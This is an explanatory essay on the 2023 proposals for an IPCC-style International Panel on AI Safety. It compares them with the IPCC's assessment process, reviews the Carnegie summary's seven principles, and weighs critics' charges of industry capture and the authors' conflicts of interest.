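# Industry and Think-Tank Blueprints for an International Panel on AI Safety in 2023

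## How the climate panel works and why AI experts wanted a copy in 2023

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. In 2023 several groups of AI researchers, company executives and think-tank staff drew up plans for a similar body on artificial intelligence. That October, seven authors proposed one such body, the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). The groups all used the IPCC as a reference point, but they disagreed about who should sit on such a panel and how much say governments and companies should have in its work.

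The AI experts wanted the new body to produce a scientific assessment, which is a review of existing research written by appointed experts for policymakers. An assessment contains no new experiments and binds nobody, but it gives governments an agreed account of the evidence from which to start negotiating. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say that countries needed a shared scientific understanding to make the progress they have made on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though such understanding does not guarantee cooperation.

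### A panel of governments

The IPCC grew out of two meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where scientists discussed signs that the climate was warming and that people were partly responsible. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988. In 1995, an IPCC report described "a discernible human influence on global climate". *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls those words historic.

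The panel has 195 member governments. Any country that belongs to the UN or to the World Meteorological Organization may take part. Government delegates make the main decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau of experts to guide the scientific work. Scientists serve as authors in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and ways to limit it. Each group writes its own report, and a shorter synthesis report then combines their findings.

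IPCC authors review published research and judge how far it supports a given conclusion, but the IPCC does no research of its own. In a factsheet, the IPCC (2021) calls its reports "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A report may set out the risks under different scenarios and discuss possible responses, but it does not tell governments which response to choose. In 2021, for example, the IPCC concluded that the world could not hold warming near 1.5°C, or even 2°C, without immediate, rapid and large-scale emissions cuts, but it left the decision on whether to make them to governments.

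IPCC authors are volunteers. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* explains that their institutions support them while they work and their governments usually pay for their travel, with central funds available for scientists from developing countries. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions. The United States has given about 30% of all contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure because it is not a treaty. A government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating authors and paying, and the US government had already stopped doing all three most of a year earlier.

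### One report from outline to approval

*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* illustrates the IPCC's procedure. It was the first working group's contribution to the panel's sixth assessment, which the member governments decided in February 2015 to produce.

Every report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, the Bureau and outside organisations with observer status nominate experts, and a selection of these experts drafts an outline. The outline then goes to the member governments, who agree the scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck points out in *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, that the outline sets the overall narrative of the report because it contains the chapter titles and a list of indicative topics. Governments use the occasion to define the report's mandate and suggest questions for it to address. They also examine its terminology, which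 can lead to disputes before anyone has written a chapter.

The IPCC then selects authors. On 15 September 2017 it invited the same three kinds of nominator to put names forward within six weeks. The Bureaux of the three working groups met on 29 and 30 January 2018 to choose from the nominees. Governments can therefore nominate authors but do not pick them directly. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the selection has to cover the expertise the report needs and balance gender, region and level of development, and it should mix experienced IPCC authors with new ones. For the 2021 report, 63% of those chosen were new to the process and 41% came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition.

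The team had 234 members, of whom 31 coordinated chapters, 167 were lead authors and 36 were review editors, who make sure that authors deal properly with criticism. Another 517 people contributed material on particular points. The IPCC's press release for the report, *Climate change widespread, rapid, and intensifying* (2021), gives the number of countries represented as 66, but the IPCC's web page for the report gives 64.

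These authors cited more than 14,000 publications. They give priority to peer-reviewed work, which other specialists have checked before publication, but they may also use reports from governments and industry if they verify the quality themselves. For the sixth assessment, they could cite a journal paper only if the journal had accepted it by a deadline roughly one to three months before they completed their final draft.

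IPCC authors discuss what the evidence shows instead of voting on it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which explains the IPCC to AI researchers, describes repeated meetings with time set aside for disagreement. If the authors still cannot agree, they say so in the text, using a standard vocabulary in which each likelihood term corresponds to a numerical range, and they may present competing interpretations side by side.

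Review takes place in rounds, which the IPCC (2024) describes in a factsheet:

- Experts comment on a first draft of the full report. They put themselves forward, and the IPCC accepts them on the basis of relevant expertise.
- The authors revise, and also write a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short text intended for governments. Experts and governments review both documents at the same time.
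- The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.

For the 2021 report, these rounds drew 23,462, then 51,387, then 3,158 comments, a total of 78,007 from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. Reviewers may not quote or circulate the drafts while work continues, but the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is final, so outsiders can check how the authors handled an objection.

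People most often associate the IPCC with the last stage. From 26 July 2021, government delegates met online for two weeks and went through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agreed on the wording. The summary is about 30 pages long, and the full report about 2,500. Authors take part in the session, and any change a delegate requests must be consistent with the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2024) reserves the word "approval" for this line-by-line procedure. Synthesis reports go through "adoption", a section-by-section discussion. The long chapters receive only "acceptance", which means that governments recognise them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without negotiating the text. After acceptance, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor edits or to make them consistent with the approved summary.

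The governments approved the 2021 report six and a half years after deciding to start the sixth assessment. The pandemic accounts for a few months of this, since the IPCC had planned to release the report in April 2021. According to Pouget and colleagues, a full cycle typically takes five to seven years.

Governments also set the budget and the timetable, so a disagreement among them can hold up the scientists' work, as it has in the current, seventh cycle. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by 2028, in time for that year's UN climate summit and a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting. They argue that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour and lets more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but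 impasse over its report timeline continues*). On 4 December 2026 the members agreed a budget for 2027, after failing to do so in Addis Ababa in October, and put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the first working group, called that announcement "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*).

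The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the IPCC's younger counterpart for nature. Ninety-four governments established it in Panama City in April 2012, and the InterAcademy Partnership notes that it is not a UN body. Its member governments also approve summaries, though usually in less detail than the IPCC's do, and it forms and dissolves working groups as needed.

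### What changed in 2023

Before 2023, the Global Partnership on AI, with twenty-eight member countries and the European Union, was already researching a range of AI topics. According to Pouget and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave momentum to the idea of a dedicated scientific body. OpenAI's chatbot gave the public access to a general-purpose AI system, and attention shifted to the most advanced models and what they might do next.

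Warnings from inside the field followed within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Industry leaders rarely say this about their own product. Governments had to decide how to respond, but experts disagreed widely about how soon such dangers might arrive, if at all, and officials had no agreed summary of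 the evidence to consult.

Much of this debate concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models at the frontier in 2023 are well behind it today. The term also excludes many AI systems already in use, such as facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos or news.

In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities argued for handling the risks of AI internationally in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They noted that people can use or misuse an AI system far from the country where a company built it, and gave the examples of systems able to invent dangerous chemicals or help write cyberweapons. A country that regulates its own developers well is still exposed to what happens elsewhere, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to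 regulate lightly. Ho and colleagues thought that agreement about the risks would help states adopt common safety practices, and they listed the IPCC and IPBES among the precedents for a body that could build that agreement.

Such a body would need information, and companies held most of it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that industry produced 51 of the most notable AI models of 2023, while academia produced 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, when over 70% went to industry. A review of the major developers found that they published almost nothing about the effects of their products. Climate scientists can work largely from public measurements and academic studies, but anyone assessing frontier AI also needs proprietary information that companies don't publish, including test results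 and records of how customers use their models.

This made it hard to exclude the companies, but including them was risky because a company that supplies the evidence can choose what to supply, and its employees may be the only people able to interpret it. Critics of industry involvement feared regulatory capture, in which rules or public bodies come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because an overseer that depends on an industry for data and staff can come to see problems as the industry does.

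The UK government gave these discussions a date to work towards by scheduling the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. The IPAIS proposal came out only days before the summit opened. Political leaders, company executives and researchers attended, and twenty-eight countries signed a joint declaration on AI risks. With the support of these countries and the European Union, the UK also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, to "facilitate a shared science-based understanding of the risks associated with frontier AI". It became the International AI Safety Report.

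## The International Panel on AI Safety proposed in October 2023

In August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman published a plan that included an AI counterpart to the IPCC. Bremmer is the founder of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and in 2023 ran Inflection AI. Their plan proposed three new institutions, of which only the scientific panel had no powers over companies or models. In October, they and five co-authors proposed a scientific panel alone, the IPAIS.

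### Three institutions in the August plan

In *The AI Power Paradox*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that governments "neither understand nor control AI". Outside China, they wrote, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where. Legislators could not keep pace, they said. The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law then in preparation, would not apply in full before 2026, by which time they expected models to have "advanced beyond recognition". They also saw little use in regulating AI in only some countries, because anyone can copy a model once it is in circulation. They concluded that AI companies should attend international AI summits and sign any agreements. States would keep a final veto over policy, and governments would have to guard against regulatory capture.

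Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) explains the label for this approach. Financial supervisors use the word "macroprudential" for work on dangers to the financial system as a whole, such as a wave of bank failures. A "technoprudential" institution would look for dangers to global stability from AI and reduce them before they materialise, without choking off innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted at least three institutions of this kind:

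- An Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence would establish the facts. It would evaluate the state of AI, assess the risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions, and its reports would inform international negotiations.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises. Its model was the Financial Stability Board, through which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate a response. The new board would deal directly with large technology companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.
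- An arms-control regime would slow the spread of dangerous systems. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up monitoring of advanced chips and data centres, perhaps with a third party to police it.

Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a short version of the plan, gives the panel its name and specifies that the United Nations would convene it. In the essay, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote only that the UN had set up the IPCC and that AI needed a similar body.

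Bremmer and Suleyman thought effective policymaking was impossible without agreement on what AI is and what harm it might do. That claim is too strong for domestic regulation, since EU legislators were already writing a law without such agreement. It is more convincing for negotiations between the United States and China, since each would have reason to distrust the other's evidence. The August panel also needed no powers of its own because the other two institutions would have them. Bremmer and Suleyman expected licensing and safety testing to follow within a few years. In July, seven AI developers, including Suleyman's company, had made voluntary safety pledges, which the essay calls no substitute for binding law.

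### The Financial Times article

On 19 October, two weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park, Suleyman argued for a panel again, this time with Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), in the *Financial Times* article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, called it the International Panel on AI Safety. They left out the stability board and the arms-control regime, and did not say who would convene the panel in place of the UN. They also dropped "Intergovernmental" from the panel's name and added "Safety", without explaining either change.

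Suleyman and Schmidt were also more wary of regulation than Bremmer and Suleyman had been in August. They argued that lawmakers needed to understand what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the main risks lie before they "charge head first into over-regulating". The panel would tell lawmakers which models exist, what those models can do, what risks they carry, who is using them and where, and what the latest research suggests about the future. It would also consider where models might be in three years. Suleyman and Schmidt expected this information to give early warning of dangers and, over time, to make reporting on AI more consistent around the world.

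Computer scientists and researchers, not diplomats or political appointees, would lead and staff the panel. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but the IPCC itself consists of governments, so the article is only partly right to present this as the way the IPCC works. Neither October text gives governments a vote on the wording of reports. A panel without such a vote could publish faster and more bluntly, but governments could also more easily ignore reports they had no say in, a problem that Pouget and colleagues discussed in 2024.

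Suleyman and Schmidt followed the IPCC in keeping the panel out of primary research and policy proposals. They wrote that a more active role inevitably brings conflicts of interest. A panel would have a stake in the results of its own experiments and a reason to look for evidence supporting laws it had recommended. The narrow remit would also make the panel cheap to run. But it would only remove conflicts that come from the panel's own work, not those of members who draw a salary from an AI company or own shares in one. Critics raised the same concern about Suleyman and Schmidt.

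The panel would need unpublished information from companies, but Suleyman and Schmidt gave it no power to demand it. They relied instead on reputation and habit. The panel would give companies a trusted body to report to, set standards for what to share, and create an expectation that everyone would share it. A company in a competitive market might then be more open, since its rivals would face the same expectation. Suleyman and Schmidt thought this could work "even before legal mechanisms come into play", so they did not rule out compulsion later. If a company refused, the panel would collect whatever information was public.

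Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar call within days. In Dan Milmo's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023), a Guardian interview printed on 25 October, he said the world should "start with something like the IPCC", a scientific agreement with regular reports, and build up from there. He next wanted an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. One day there might also be a body that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency audits nuclear programmes. He did not think any of these comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI.

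Hassabis therefore treated the panel as the first of several stages, which is closer to the August plan than to the *Financial Times* article. Milmo also reported that UK officials supported an IPCC-style panel but were thought to want it under UN auspices. If so, they preferred a convenor, the UN, that Suleyman and Schmidt had left out of their plan to launch IPAIS at the UK's summit. Hassabis has since moved on from starting with reports. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he proposed a body that would be funded by the industry and answer to the US government, with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

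### The Carnegie summary and its seven principles

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the fullest version of the plan on 27 October. Suleyman, Schmidt and Bremmer had four new co-authors: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president and a former justice of the Supreme Court of California; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Philip Zelikow, a historian who had directed the staff of the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Carnegie noted that it takes no institutional position on public policy and that the views were the authors' own.

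*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) is about 600 words long. It is labeled "Summary" and consists mostly of a mission statement and seven design principles. Each principle is a sentence or two long, and most would require the panel to do a good deal of work or make a difficult choice.

#### Global engagement

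The panel should include experts from around the world, so that "responsible governments" and companies everywhere trust its research. It would need scientists from China as well as the United States, and some from the many countries that have no large AI developer. The IPCC can ask its member governments for nominations, but a panel without member governments would need another way to find computer scientists in cities such as Nairobi or Jakarta. Otherwise it would tend to recruit people its founders already knew. The proposal did not specify which governments counted as responsible, or whether it would matter if the others distrusted the panel.

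#### Science-led and expert-driven

The panel's analyses should be independent of "opinion and commercial bias", and its members should come from the private sector, academia, government and civil society. The membership rule is a little looser than the one in the *Financial Times*. Suleyman and Schmidt had specifically excluded political appointees and diplomats there, but the summary does not, though a government scientist could serve under either text.

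Including company staff while keeping out commercial bias is the hard part. These staff know the most about unreleased models, and their employers have the most to lose from an unfavourable report. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of risk specialists, describes this difficulty for any AI body modelled on the IPCC. Frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively, and an assessment body has to withstand that pressure without giving up the broad participation that makes people accept its findings. IPAIS would have needed to decide which tasks company employees could do. For instance, they might supply data and comment on drafts but not write conclusions about their employer's models.

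#### Focused

The third principle restricts the panel to safety and security, which the authors called the most urgent challenge in AI governance, and leaves everything else to other forums. A narrow remit makes for shorter reports and fewer disputes, but someone must decide what counts as safety. Help with building a biological weapon clearly counts. It is less clear whether safety includes a medical system that performs worse for some groups of patients, or a flood of convincing fake videos before an election.

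In August, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governance to address misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses as well as weapons and loss of control. The summary doesn't list risks, and its mission statement suggests a scope broader than safety by promising "comprehensive clarity" about AI, including its uses. Critics who favored a broader scope, including the proposers of a Global AI Observatory, thought it was a mistake to limit the panel to safety.

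#### Impartial

The proposal explained impartiality as respect for corporate intellectual property, so that all major actors would feel comfortable giving the panel detailed information. A company that has spent heavily on a new training method will not describe it to people who might publish it. Without knowing about the method, the panel may misjudge what the next models will be able to do.

To keep such a promise, the panel would need confidentiality agreements and secure storage, and it would have to stop members who work for one company from reading another's files. It would also have to decide how much of that material it could publish. An IPAIS report might contain conclusions that nobody outside the panel could check, whereas readers of an IPCC report can look up the publications behind a conclusion. If each company decided what counted as its intellectual property, it could withhold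 an embarrassing test result on the same grounds as a valuable method.

Workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for collecting sensitive information through a neutral body. NASA runs the system, which was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. It supports the authors' belief that people will tell a body without enforcement powers things they would not tell a regulator. But the system collects reports of safety incidents, while an AI panel would also want to know about products still in development, which companies have stronger commercial reasons to hide.

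#### Minimizing entanglement with politics

Under this principle, the panel should not acquire regulatory or policymaking authority. It could not license a model, inspect a laboratory or order a company to delay a release. It would influence decisions only if governments respected its work enough to use it. This fits the previous principle, since a company risks less by confiding in a body that cannot punish it.

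Unlike the August proposal, this one gave international powers to neither the panel nor any other body. The seven authors expected IPAIS to work alongside a network of safety institutes, voluntary measures, national initiatives and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed in July 2023. If the panel had reported a serious danger, none of these could have required a company in another country to act on it. The authors hoped a successful panel might "pave the way for further cooperation", but did not say what kind.

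At least one of them now wants regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each published a detailed statement in favour of regulating frontier AI. This does not contradict the 2023 text, which gave the panel no powers and took no position on whether governments should regulate.

Even with no authority, the panel could not have stayed out of politics. A finding that one country's models were the most dangerous would be political whoever wrote it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He says an institution that fails to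 balance the two loses its authority. The seven authors provided for the scientists' freedom but left "broad international buy-in" for later discussion.

#### Internationally recognized benchmarks

The panel should be able to advance new benchmarks for tracking progress in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. According to the mission statement, the panel would use agreed metrics where possible, and where none existed "it would help produce them".

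The two October texts disagree most clearly on this point. Building a benchmark is primary research. It involves choosing which abilities to measure, writing the tasks, keeping the answers out of the models' training data and testing each new model under the same conditions, all of which takes staff, computing power and access to the models. The work is also never finished. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A panel that produced benchmarks would have been more expensive than Suleyman and Schmidt expected. It would also have had the kind of conflict they wanted to avoid, because it would have judged evidence from tests it had helped to design.

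The texts are compatible if "help produce" means that the panel would specify what to measure and others would build the tests. The mission statement does assign direct research to the safety institutes, but no international network of institutes existed in October 2023. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described the UK's own AI Safety Institute as new. Governments did not agree to form a network until May 2024, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In its first months, IPAIS would have had to build benchmarks itself, ask the companies to build them, or do without.

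#### Independent

The last principle is a stable funding base that allows "complete analytic independence". The panel would need money that no single donor could withdraw in response to an unwelcome finding, such as a large endowment or fixed payments from many countries over several years. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions and has no such protection, as the loss of US funding in 2025 showed.

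### How the panel might have answered a question about the next three years

The proposal contains no example of an assessment. Its question about where models might be in three years is a good test, because three years have passed since October 2023.

The panel would first have had to decide what to measure. It could have used existing benchmarks, an input such as the computing power that developers use to train a model, or both. Estimates of how fast that computing power has grown conflict. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computation behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. At that rate, the leading models of October 2026 would use 1,000 times as much as those of October 2023. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the growth had been four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over three years. Checking which rate fits the record is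 ordinary assessment work, and specialists can do much of it with published data.

It was harder to predict whether the trend would continue, because that depended on how much companies planned to spend on chips and data centres. If several companies had shared their plans under the promise of confidentiality, the panel could have published a combined range without revealing any one company's figure. If they had refused, the panel would have had to rely on public announcements.

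The panel would then have had to judge what the extra computing power would achieve. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), whose interim version of May 2024 drew on 75 experts, addressed almost the same question. It considered whether developers would go on increasing resources rapidly, whether this would lead to rapid advances, and how much improvements in algorithms would contribute. It found no consensus. Some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely.

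IPAIS would probably have had to report a similar split, which fits poorly with the principles' call for a scientific consensus and for analysis independent of opinion. Such forecasts rest on expert opinion about which trends will last. IPCC authors state such disagreements openly and describe uncertainty in standard terms. The seven authors did not adopt that practice or suggest another.

A single forecast based on the trend in October 2023 would have been too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in an index of the best models' capabilities accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, a panel that extended the trend from October 2023 would have predicted a gain of 20 points over two years. With the pace at 19 points a year from April 2024, the gain would have been about 34. Progress on the time horizon benchmark from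 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the leading companies. Outsiders had little chance of foreseeing this in 2023, and the people best placed to foresee it worked inside those companies. This is a strong argument for the authors' effort to win the companies' confidence, but also a reason to worry about a panel that could not require the companies to disclose anything.

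A wide range with an explanation of the disagreement would still have helped governments. They would have learned that experts could not rule out very fast progress, and they could have prepared for it. The panel would not have advised them to pass a particular law or restrict a particular model, since that would have been a policy proposal.

The panel would also have had to report in time. It was to evaluate AI "regularly", but the proposal set no interval. If the panel had started work in October 2023 and taken the five to seven years of an IPCC cycle, it would have published its three-year forecast in 2028 at the earliest.

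### What the authors left undecided

Suleyman and colleagues described what the panel should be like but left open most of the rules needed to achieve it. They ended with a short paragraph of issues for further discussion: finding long-term funding, winning broad international support, making sure that "the governance structure serves the organization's purposes" and protecting the panel's credibility against politicisation and controversy.

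- **Who appoints the members.** The texts describe suitable members but not the people who would choose them. Nominations from governments would bring back some of the politics that the authors wanted to avoid, although the UK accepted this for Bengio's report, for which 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel. National science academies could nominate experts instead, or the founders could pick a first group who then chose their own successors. In that last case the founders' views would shape the panel for years.
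- **Who pays.** Governments, companies and private foundations are all possible funders, and the authors neither chose among them nor excluded any. They set no limit on the share that one source could provide. They gave no budget either, beyond the remark in the *Financial Times* that the panel would be cheap.
- **How to handle conflicts of interest.** The authors wanted both private-sector expertise and freedom from commercial bias, but they proposed no rule on declaring shares, consultancy fees or past employment. Nor did they say whether an employee of Anthropic, for example, could assess evidence about Anthropic's models.
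- **How a report gets approved.** Neither October text sets out a process of peer review, a rule for deciding when the members agree or a way for a minority to record its dissent.

The IPCC's published rounds of review offered a detailed model that the authors could have adopted or changed. Bommasani adds that in 2010 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had the InterAcademy Council independently review the IPCC's whole process. Such openness would have been harder for IPAIS because some of its evidence would have been confidential. It could have asked a few outside reviewers to sign the same confidentiality agreements as its members. Otherwise, readers would have had to accept some of its findings without an independent check.

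Bremmer and Suleyman's *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023, repeats their view that companies should be parties to international agreements on AI. It also mentions that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a body modeled on the IPCC to monitor AI risks, but it does not mention IPAIS.

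## The objection that AI executives were designing their own oversight

The IPAIS proposal had seven authors. Two ran companies whose models the panel would have assessed, and a third had invested in both. People in that position have an interest in what governments hear about AI, so critics of industry influence object to letting them design the body that informs governments. The strength of the objection depends on what each author had at stake and whether the design would have let those interests affect the panel's findings.

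### What the seven authors had at stake

Suleyman was chief executive and co-founder of Inflection AI, which launched the chatbot Pi in May 2023. In June, Inflection AI (2023) announced $1.3 billion in new funding, which brought its total to $1.525 billion. It was building what it called the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei was already chief executive of Anthropic in May 2021, when the company announced an early funding round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021).

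Schmidt invested in Anthropic's 2021 round and in both of Inflection's, in early 2022 and June 2023, though neither company disclosed how much he put in. He wrote the October *Financial Times* article with Inflection's chief executive, four months after his second investment in the company. The body of the article refers to "those of us working in the field" but mentions no investments. Carnegie's biographical note on Schmidt also omits them, though it lists his years at Google and his chairmanship of a US commission on AI and national security. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called for an IPCC-like body that October, had also invested in Inflection's first round.

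Matheny was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, chosen by the company's board after a year-long search. Like the other trustees, he had no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (September 2023) describes how the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and within four years they were to elect a majority. Their task is to make sure the company balances its shareholders' interests with the public's. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the structure as an attempt to combine a degree of independence with "a close working relationship between the company and the Trust". Matheny therefore co-wrote the proposal with the chief executive of a company whose directors he would help to choose. He left the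 Trust in December 2023.

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the same Trust in January 2026, more than two years after the proposal, so the appointment is not evidence that he had an interest in 2023, when he was running Carnegie. According to the announcement, existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee has a financial stake in it. The announcements by Inflection and Anthropic do not name the other two authors, Bremmer and Zelikow.

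### Two critics in the autumn of 2023

A week after Suleyman and Schmidt's article, Norman Lewis attacked the plan in *AI hysteria is out of control*, published in the online magazine *spiked*. Lewis, a visiting research fellow at MCC Brussels, agreed with them that politicians needed to know what they were regulating. But he argued that the wildest claims about AI came from the experts themselves, and that a panel of experts would give those claims official standing and lead to terrible regulation. He thought proposals to license advanced AI were really meant to lock in the existing tech giants' advantages. He also feared that a panel would take the debate away from the public and into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies".

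Parts of this attack are wrong or poorly supported. Lewis wrote that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel "to regulate the technology", but they did not. He called the IPCC a "debate-ender" that existed to shut out dissent, although the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' answers. His evidence of self-interest concerned other people, such as the chair of the UK government's AI task force and a group of policy fellows in Washington whose salaries came from an organisation with ties to AI companies. He did not mention Inflection or Schmidt's investments, which would have been stronger evidence. His worry about who gets to speak for the science is still reasonable, and it applies whether or not the experts exaggerate the danger.

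Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a broader charge at the Bletchley Park summit. "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," she told *TIME* (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). She was talking about the summit and did not mention IPAIS. She argued that it was not enough for companies to say they wanted regulation, because rules made on the industry's terms would entrench the industry further. In her speech to ministers and executives (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*), she traced the problem to a few companies that had accumulated the data, computing power, talent and capital.

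Kak and Lewis had little in common politically. Lewis thought the dangers were largely imaginary, while Kak spoke of serious harms to privacy and safety that had already happened. But both expected the largest companies to gain from rules those companies had helped shape. Kak's charge is relevant to IPAIS because Suleyman and Schmidt proposed the panel as a practical outcome for the same summit, and because the panel would have depended on the same companies for information.

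### Who chooses the questions

Even an honest panel can mislead governments if someone with an interest in the answers chooses its questions. The IPAIS proposal limited the panel to safety and security and left everything else to other forums. Some critics complained that this focus on frontier risks crowded out attention to present harms. The limit would also have kept the panel from studying the concentration of power that Kak described, which the head of a large AI company might prefer an official body not to study.

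The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They use "capture" only for industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest, and they list 15 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and donations to the funding of academics. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of these in Europe. They showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

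Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other mechanism. It includes steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others, and setting the standards and measures that regulators later adopt. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, although it covers only a small part of the problems. Another said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more data than their critics and can always produce more. Both complaints could have applied to IPAIS, which would have promoted benchmarks and focused on technical understanding.

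The figure of 15 out of 17 has limits as evidence. The interviewees were not a random sample, none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the question was about US government policy. The figure shows what worried informed outsiders but cannot show how often companies succeed. Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that they had. Wei and colleagues did the study within RAND, which Matheny headed, though the study does not examine the IPAIS proposal.

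The panel would have had no power to regulate, so Lewis was wrong to describe it as a regulator. But that does not answer the argument about agenda-setting, which works by shaping what regulators believe. The IPCC has no regulatory power either, and interested parties still try to influence it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a meeting of experts, says that governments that prefer low estimates of risk have been able to put pressure on the IPCC because it works by consensus. It also says that the IPCC's reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. The paper bases its warning about commercial pressure on an AI body on this precedent.

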